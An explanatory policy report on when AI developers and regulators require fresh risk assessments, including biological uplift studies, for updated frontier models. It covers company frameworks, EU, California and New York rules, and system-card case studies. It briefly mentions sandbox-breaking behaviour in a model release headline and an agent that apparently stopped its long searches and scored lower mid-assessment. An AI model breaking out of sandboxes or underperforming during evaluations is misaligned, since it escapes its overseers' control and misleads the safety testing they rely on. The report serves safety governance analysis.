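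Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", and compares the scores with preset levels that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Staff then compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or that it hasn't and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive".

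A deep dive is the closest thing in the framework to a full assessment, but OpenAI doesn't specify what it must include. It may involve expert red-teaming, consultations, resource-intensive evaluations by outside organisations, or anything else the group requests. The framework mentions biology laboratory studies once, in brackets, as an example of such an outside evaluation. The group could comply with the framework whether it ordered an uplift study for every major model or never ordered one.

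OpenAI says it chose this arrangement because it now releases better models more often and needs tests that can keep pace. The framework's introduction describes combining automated tests with "periodic deeper dives" to validate them, but the rules that follow don't specify how often these should happen. The Safety Advisory Group decides when to do one, so OpenAI could release many models without checking its automated tests against new evidence from people. This looks like the framework's weakest point, because everything else in it depends on those tests being right.

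The group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". A large laboratory trial seldom fits within a release schedule.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is its version of the usual threshold for helping novices. A model reaches it by giving them "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI can judge this from all the available evidence, without measuring anyone's performance. If a model seems likely to cross the threshold, OpenAI can also start work on safeguards before deciding whether it has.

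Uplift studies may become less relevant at the next level, "Critical", which a model can reach in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and a study with experts might test this in some harmless form. It can also complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, given suitable tools and equipment, in which case there is no human performance to measure.

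OpenAI allows for reassessment even when the model hasn't changed. It treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it, and says it will watch for better techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". The policy again sets no date or measurable condition, but the principle is good.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

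Google DeepMind first set numerical testing intervals much like Anthropic's. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By September 2025 it had dropped these intervals. It now promised a further risk assessment for later versions of a released model if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

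Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework names two stages of assessment. In a "material capability change assessment", the company examines how much the model has changed, and in a "critical capability assessment", it examines whether the model has reached one of the company's danger levels. Google DeepMind also uses alert thresholds, test results set low enough to give a warning before a model reaches a danger level. Like Anthropic, it considers change since an earlier model, and like OpenAI, it considers distance from a threshold. As with their policies, the weakness is that the company has to decide what is "material".

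Under its February 2025 framework, Amazon will re-evaluate a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully enhance its underlying capabilities. An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to show a capability gain before re-evaluation is required. Amazon also lists uplift studies among its methods, alongside automated benchmarks and expert red-teaming, which is more than most developers do. However, listing them does not commit Amazon to running one for each update.

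Microsoft's framework from the same month has two stages. Microsoft first tests a model's general abilities, such as reasoning, as leading indicators of dangerous ones. If the results are at frontier level, it then assesses the dangerous abilities themselves in more depth. This approach works well for broad advances in a new model, but less well for an update that improves one narrow skill, such as planning a virology experiment.

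Meta and xAI focused on what makes a model unacceptable and said less about when an update should prompt a reassessment. In February 2025, Meta defined its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to particular catastrophic scenarios, including whether it gives "significant uplift" towards carrying one out. In August 2025, one of xAI's criteria was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This measures safeguards rather than ability, so a new model could be far more useful to an attacker than the last one and still meet the criterion if it refused as often.

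### One update under four sets of rules

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. A developer fully assesses a model and releases a fine-tuned version two months later. The new version's improvement in biology is equivalent to a 2x gain in effective compute, and it can operate protein-design software.

Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, the developer would have had to test again a month later, when the three months were up. Under its 2025 rules, the developer would not have had to test again for another four months, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer was worried about the software. Under the current rules, the developer must decide whether the new version is "significantly more capable". If it decides not, it does not have to cover the version until the next Risk Report. OpenAI's 2025 framework is the most likely of the four to require tests before release, because the protein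 software could count as a significant new feature that makes the old report inapplicable.

None of these rules would require an uplift study of the new version, though the people in charge could choose to order one under any of them. The same is true of a much larger advance. A 10x gain would have triggered a comprehensive assessment under Anthropic's 2025 policy and would almost certainly lead to automated tests under OpenAI's, but both companies could complete that work without recruiting any participants.

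The table compares the policies with the clearest rules for updates.

| Policy | What triggers a full assessment | Reference model | Who decides | Uplift study required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Tests at every 4x gain in effective compute and every three months, with harder tests if simple ones give a warning | The model at the previous round of tests | The schedule sets the date; Anthropic judges the results | No |
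| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A 4x gain, six months of accumulated improvements, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's request | The last model to have a comprehensive assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a "significantly more capable" public model | None for Risk Reports; for separate analyses, all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and Trust approval in some cases | No |
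| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A request from the Safety Advisory Group, after automated tests | No fixed model; OpenAI looks at the capability threshold and its existing reports | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides | No; a laboratory study is one example of a deep dive |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | The earlier version of the model | Google DeepMind | No |
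| Amazon (February 2025) | A major update that could meaningfully enhance capabilities | The deployed version | Amazon | No; uplift studies are one of its listed methods |

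## What do laws and official codes require when a model is updated?

The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice contain the most detailed official rules on updated models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are shorter. All of them require a developer to act when a model changes enough, but none requires an uplift study, and the developer usually makes the first decision about how much change is enough.

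The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include helping people make biological weapons. One way to comply is to follow the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the chapter for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet the Act's obligations another way.

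The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they wrote the rules with only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

### The full assessment before release

A company that signs the code must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It also writes a Model Report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

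The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, but it can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The model can be released without the Office's approval of the report.

The code mentions human uplift studies once, in a list of example methods that also includes question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. The developer chooses methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", so it can assess biological risk without testing any people. This is a little odd, because the code describes that risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which depends on what people can do.

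Some models arguably still need an uplift study. Evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If a model already passes every automated test that could have ruled out danger, more of the same tests won't show how much it helps a novice, and a controlled trial might be the only method that meets this standard. But the code also makes the depth of an assessment proportionate to the risk and gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, so the drafters evidently expected something shorter than a laboratory trial. As under Anthropic's earlier policy, a developer can also add safeguards instead of determining how much the model helps.

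When evaluating a model, developers must draw out at least as much of its ability as a realistic attacker could, and outside evaluators must normally test it as well. The suggested signs of a sound result include large enough samples and adequate statistical power, so a developer that chose to run an uplift study would have trouble defending one with eight participants.

A developer repeating the full assessment does not have to redo any part that is "still appropriate", so it could reuse an old uplift study if the result still described what people can do with the new version.

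### Lighter tests at trigger points

Between full assessments, developers must run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "appropriate trigger points". These tests don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment. Each developer chooses the trigger points and justifies them in a safety framework that it gives to the AI Office. The code suggests basing them on time, training computation, stages of development, who has access, the computation a model uses to answer, or what the model can do with its tools and surroundings.

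Anthropic's former rule, a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of improvements, would fit this description, and much looser rules would too if the developer could justify them. The code sets no default interval for the lighter tests.

Depending on the results, the developer may have to widen its assessment or repeat the full one. It must also consider serious incidents and what it learns by monitoring the model after release, so a model can need to be reassessed even if the developer hasn't changed it.

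### When an update reopens the assessment

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". Doing so involves another full assessment, apart from any parts that still hold. The code's examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in what the model can do, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation when it answers
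- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were misleading, or much better methods of testing.

The first example covers most of the ways developers improve a model without training a new one. It explicitly includes tools, so a developer can't dismiss new protein-design software just because the model's weights are the same. The last example is especially relevant to uplift studies. If an outside group's trial found that novices did far better with a model than its developer had assumed, the developer might have to reopen its assessment even though it hadn't changed the model.

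The deadline for a new assessment depends on what prompted it. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment before the changed version goes on the market. If the cause is an incident or new evidence, the developer should finish within "a reasonable amount of time". The code sets a firm deadline only for deliberate updates, so a large uplift study of an update would have to begin well before the update was ready.

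A developer's safety case must include a margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about improvements to the model after the assessment. The Model Report must outline how the developer plans to improve its models over the next six months and list the foreseeable conditions under which the safety case would fail. A careful developer could use that list to write a precise trigger, such as a score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If a later version reached that score, the developer would have trouble arguing that nothing material had changed.

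The word "materially" still leaves a gap for small improvements, and the code partly fills it with a fixed cadence. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. There are three exceptions, and any one of them is enough:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report.
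- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

The first exception is narrow because it doesn't contain the word "materially". A model that has had several small improvements should therefore get a new assessment at six months, even if no single improvement justified one when it was made. The second exception saves a developer from reassessing a model it is about to surpass, and the new model will need its own assessment anyway. The code doesn't specify what happens if the new model's launch is delayed. The third exception could excuse far more models than the first two.

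### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

This rule lets a developer do less for a model that is no more dangerous than one it already has good reason to accept. The developer applies the rule to each risk separately, so a model might qualify when the risk is biological weapons but not when it is cyberattacks.

The developer first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model whose risks the full assessment found acceptable and whose Model Report the AI Office has received, or any model that was on the market before the code's publication. In either case, the developer must know the model well enough to make the comparison and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The code assumes that a company knows its own models well enough.

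Under the exception for older models, a reference model need not have had the code's full assessment. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is old enough to qualify if it meets the other conditions. The exception should matter more for small or distilled models than for new frontier models, which are much more capable than anything from early 2025.

The comparison with the reference model then has three requirements. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

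The benchmark condition is less strict than it sounds because the code lets developers disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk. Benchmarks can also miss an increase, since even a much better successor can't score much higher than a reference model that already gets nearly every question right. The requirement to consider other known differences and the instruction to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error should catch some of these cases, but the code gives no number for either.

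A developer whose model passes the comparison still has most of the work to do, as the table shows.

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Full assessment before release | Still required, apart from the outside evaluations |
| Testing by independent outside evaluators | Excused for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Excused for that risk |
| Model Report for the AI Office | Still required, and must justify the comparison |
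| New assessment after a material change | Still required |
| Updated report every six months | Excused if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Excused |

The main requirements the developer can skip are outside scrutiny and the six-month check. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do everything it skipped.

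The code is less clear on whether an excused model can become the reference for the next one. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, with outside evaluators, and then releases model B as similarly safe to A. B has been through the developer's own assessment and the AI Office has B's report, so B seems to meet the conditions for a safe reference model. The developer could then compare model C with B alone, which the code does not expressly forbid.

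B arguably shouldn't count as a reference model. When a reference model loses its status, the code requires developers to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for any model that relied on it. This implies that B never completed the full assessment a reference model needs, because it skipped the outside evaluations. The code also calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The stricter reading seems to serve that purpose better, because the looser one would allow a series of small updates to produce a model very different from the last one outsiders tested. But the wording supports either reading, and brief official guidance could settle the question.

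### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These penalties are for breaking the Act, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission could therefore test an updated model even if its developer had decided that the change was too small to reassess. How often it could do so depends on its staffing. When the code came out, the code's drafters backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

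### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card can serve as the report.

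The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A numerical rule like Anthropic's old 4x threshold would satisfy this requirement, but a description of how a committee decides probably would too.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test either. The report it requires covers whatever assessments the developer made under its own framework. If that framework lets the developer rely on last year's evidence for a modified model, SB 53 doesn't require anything newer.

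The law defines a frontier model more exactly, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Small updates therefore add up toward the threshold for coverage, but the law keeps no such running total for deciding whether a covered model has been substantially modified.

The law also contains something like a baseline for uplift. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline is therefore a world without these models, so a developer can't discount dangerous information merely because a rival's chatbot already provides it. However, the exclusion covers only information and doesn't address the kind of help that an uplift study measures, such as finding the mistake in a failed experiment.

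Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. A company that promised to run an uplift study after every 4x gain would have to do so or change the framework. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of penalties gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because a vague trigger is harder to violate.

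New York's law will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, which the New York State Senate published as bill S. 8828, closely follows California's law. It has the same rule for a "substantially modified" model, also leaves that term undefined, and requires no test. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

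The main difference between New York's law and California's is that a New York regulator can add detail. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It could plausibly define when a model is "substantially modified". California has no equivalent process for that phrase. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

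Earlier versions of both states' bills included outside audits. SB 53's sponsors removed the audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. New York dropped audits from its final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Proposals for stricter rules in 2026

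In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors. The laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, but an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom cited several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and convened experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws.

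Their recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing during deployment could cover updates that a developer now considers too small to report. But these are proposals, and lawmakers would still have to decide which updates need which tests.

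Congress might limit what states can require. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required large developers to hire independent auditors every six months. The auditors would check whether a developer was following its own safety plan, so they would look for an uplift study only if the plan called for one.

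The same two members' FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The Trump administration has also tried to override state laws, but as of late November it had relied on an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

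### What the developer still decides

A developer that follows all these rules must publish or submit a framework, as OpenAI has done with its Frontier Governance Framework. The developer then decides whether an update is "material" in Europe or "substantial" in the two states, which tests to run, and whether the results are good enough. It can make all three decisions without new evidence from human participants.

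Regulators can most easily check the second and third decisions, because an assessment leaves a record. The AI Office can read the Model Report and ask for details of the tests, and anyone can read a Californian transparency report. The decision that an update needs no assessment is harder to check because it may produce no report. In Europe, the six-month rule should expose some of these decisions, unless the developer treats the model as similarly safe. California has no comparable deadline for models already in public use.

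Employees may be the only people who know that a company skipped an assessment it should have done. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. New York left whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act.

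## What have developers done when they updated their models?

Developers have mostly tested updated models by running automated benchmarks and comparing the scores with an earlier model's. They have run new uplift studies much less often. The studies in system cards come mainly from Anthropic and have about ten participants per group, who write plans instead of doing laboratory work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) counted one human uplift trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

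### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Anthropic ran that trial for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which it released together in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

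Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 (an uplift of 1.70 times) and 63% with Opus 4 (2.53 times). The scores measure the quality of a plan, not rates of success, and every participant made critical errors.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out danger. That was a fair reading, given how small the trial was. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 points for both the control average and the Opus 4 average. Even if that margin describes only the spread between individual participants, which is the most favourable interpretation, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.7 and 3.6.

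No result in this trial could have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5, which Anthropic associated with significant risk. The control group averaged 25%, so a ratio of 5 would have required an average score of 125%. The trial could only suggest that a model was safe or leave its risk uncertain.

The other evidence was mixed. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger. On another it scored 0.72, in a middle range that required more testing. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the warning level of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. Deloitte's red-teamers thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

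Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which include measures to stop the model from helping people develop weapons. The company called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training to develop them. Billy Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described the launch as the first real test of the company's policy.

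Anthropic did not apply the stricter safeguards to Sonnet 4. Participants in its trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model, so the measured uplift of 1.70 times may be an underestimate. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Deloitte's experts had also found Sonnet 4 about as capable as the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, which had an uplift of 1.53 times in the same kind of trial.

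### Safeguards without proof of danger

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025. ChatGPT agent belonged to the same family as the existing model o3. It combined a terminal for running code with abilities that OpenAI already offered in other products, such as researching a subject online and operating a web browser. In an update like this, new tools may matter as much as new training.

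OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as "High" in biology, though the company acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models were already close to that threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several recent gains could together push a model past it, even if each one looked minor.

The test results show why waiting for a clear jump would have been a mistake. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It had the best score so far at correcting published laboratory protocols, but was still below the median expert. The largest gain came where its tools were most useful, on ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

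OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it could significantly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, partly because its mistakes could set even a moderately experienced person back by months. These were informed opinions, and OpenAI's decision did not depend on a controlled measurement of uplift.

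SecureBio also had a model change during its assessment. While SecureBio was testing the agent on two of its benchmarks, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores fell below o3's. Anyone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the new product was less capable than the old one.

OpenAI took precautions again in 2026, this time over cyberattacks. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. It strengthened the controls on the model's internal use and paused work that did not comply with them. By the release in September, it had determined that Astra did reach the Critical level, so the early precaution turned out to be right. When Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to Opus 4 and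 ChatGPT agent, neither company had shown that its model was over the threshold.

### Updates that developers considered small

Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest case of a developer deciding an update did not need a new study. Anthropic released it in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) says the model met neither condition for a new comprehensive assessment, which are a 4x gain in effective compute and six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic still ran automated tests to check this.

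Opus 4.1 scored about the same as Opus 4: 0.86 against 0.84 on one long virology task, 0.67 against 0.72 on the other, and 0.48 against 0.47 on questions about unusual biological engineering. Anthropic did not run an uplift trial, hire experts for red-teaming or ask its government partners for new tests before release. It relied on their assessments of Opus 4.

This decision was reasonable because Opus 4.1 already had the stricter safeguards, and a trial with ten people per group could not have detected such a small change. But the older evidence was weaker on the threshold Anthropic still had to assess, which was whether Opus 4.1 could substantially help a state programme. The Opus 4 trial tested help for people trying to make known weapons, and Anthropic's own red-teaming of Opus 4 on the state-programme threshold had consisted of two days of conversations with one expert.

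OpenAI published much less about GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Critics objected that OpenAI was selling a more capable model without publishing a safety report. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3. He also said it performed about as well as GPT-4o on the company's standard safety tests.

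The disagreement depends partly on which model GPT-4.1 is compared with. It was a clear improvement on GPT-4o, especially at coding, but not on o3, which OpenAI released with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. If o3 was more capable in every dangerous respect, its assessment covered the worst that GPT-4.1 could do. This is plausible, but OpenAI published no biology results for GPT-4.1 at launch that outsiders could have used to check it. The Opus 4.1 addendum did include scores that allowed such a check.

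By 2026, both companies regularly assessed new models by comparing them with stronger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. Anthropic similarly describes Claude Sonnet 5 as its best Sonnet model but not an advance on its larger models. Such comparisons save work if the stronger model's assessment was sound and the new model has no unusual strengths, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the new model's.

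OpenAI has also used one model's results to cover another. In the *GPT-5.5* system card, it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computation for each answer. It tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could affect the risk. The system card for *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a biology model trained from GPT-5.5, leaves out results from areas other than biology because OpenAI considers the two models comparable there. OpenAI offered the biology model only to trusted organisations, which reduces the danger from anything the tests missed.

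Some updates come so close together that the developer covers them in one document. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, added an appendix on two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, on 22 September, and added another on its always-on agents, called dots, a week later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* reports that the company assessed an update to its previous model family and then applied the same safeguards as before.

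### Human trials for the largest advances

Anthropic has continued to run uplift trials for some of its most capable models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it lists a virology uplift trial along with seven kinds of automated test and two rounds of red-teaming. In April 2026, it ran a larger set of human studies for Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6 and did not make generally available.

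The main trial asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons expertise, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 working hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic reports these averages, with results from the Opus 4.5 trial for comparison:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
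|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

A control group of six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Every protocol had critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average number of critical failures had fallen below 1.8. Mythos Preview alone did about as well as the biologists using it, so the biologists added little to this written task.

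The results for the two older models show how unreliable small trials are for tracking updates. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. With ten people per group, the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to the schedule, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. If Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 by this trial alone, it would have concluded that the model was worse than Opus 4.5.

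Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan the creation of a catastrophic biological agent. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, and they thought the results were similar to those from earlier models. Anthropic doesn't describe a control group, so the exercise shows what people produced with the model but not how much the model contributed.

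Both studies used an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview because the studies took too long to run on the final one. Anthropic then compared the snapshots on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. So even a new human study may depend on automated tests to connect its results to the model people use.

The decisions soon became harder. Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make them. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such groups more productive. It thought this reading missed the real danger, and revised the threshold in May. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the revised threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment"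 than before. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's reason for the change makes sense, because a threshold that counts any productivity gain would apply to almost every good model. But rewriting a threshold just as models approach it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the risk has changed or only the definition. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, urged Anthropic to run larger human evaluations and develop new tests with third parties. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since May.

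Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also ran an exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements.

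Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings are estimates by graders and participants, which are weaker evidence of uplift than a comparison with people who attempted the same work without the model.

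Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. This is a fair criticism, because without a stated limit it is hard to say whether 15 days is more worrying than 8.4. For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic had published the ratios that would count as acceptable or dangerous, so readers could see how close the result was.

An update can also change what the safeguards let through. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer blocked biology requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the new safeguards are equally robust. Trials that use a version of the model without safeguards can't test this claim.

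According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI based its assessment of the model partly on four automated tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of them, though OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. On one of the three, a test of practical know-how, Astra exceeded the 80% warning level only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model. This raised its score from 63% to 90%.

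OpenAI again treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. It cites "previous wet-lab uplift studies" as part of the evidence and says that more such studies might change its conclusion. All three models in the GPT-5.6 family had already been treated as High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so OpenAI did not need a new trial to justify keeping the safeguards.

Outside experts have also judged uplift without running a trial. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio's own biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help with tasks that could serve good or harmful purposes, though people still had to contribute. Such reviews are fast enough to do before a release but, like other red-teaming, they don't test what a novice could do.

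### Late assessments and other disputes

In the best-documented case of a missed deadline, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It said the extra time had allowed better elicitation, and it gave the same reason for doubling the limit.

In the same disclosure, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This was a more serious problem than the three-day delay, which probably didn't affect anyone's safety, because weak elicitation could have. Anthropic thought the risk of greatly underestimating the model's capabilities was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

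Google's delay was longer and affected a model that the public could already use. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety but had not published a card because the release was experimental. Labeling a release experimental doesn't change what an attacker could do with the model, though it may help customers decide whether to rely on it.

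Developers have also had to correct results after release. While preparing the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 system card had shown the wrong scores for two of the criteria in a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening. It published corrected scores in August, about three months after the original. For Mythos Preview, it disclosed that late in the evaluation process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It added that it wasn't confident it had found every such problem.

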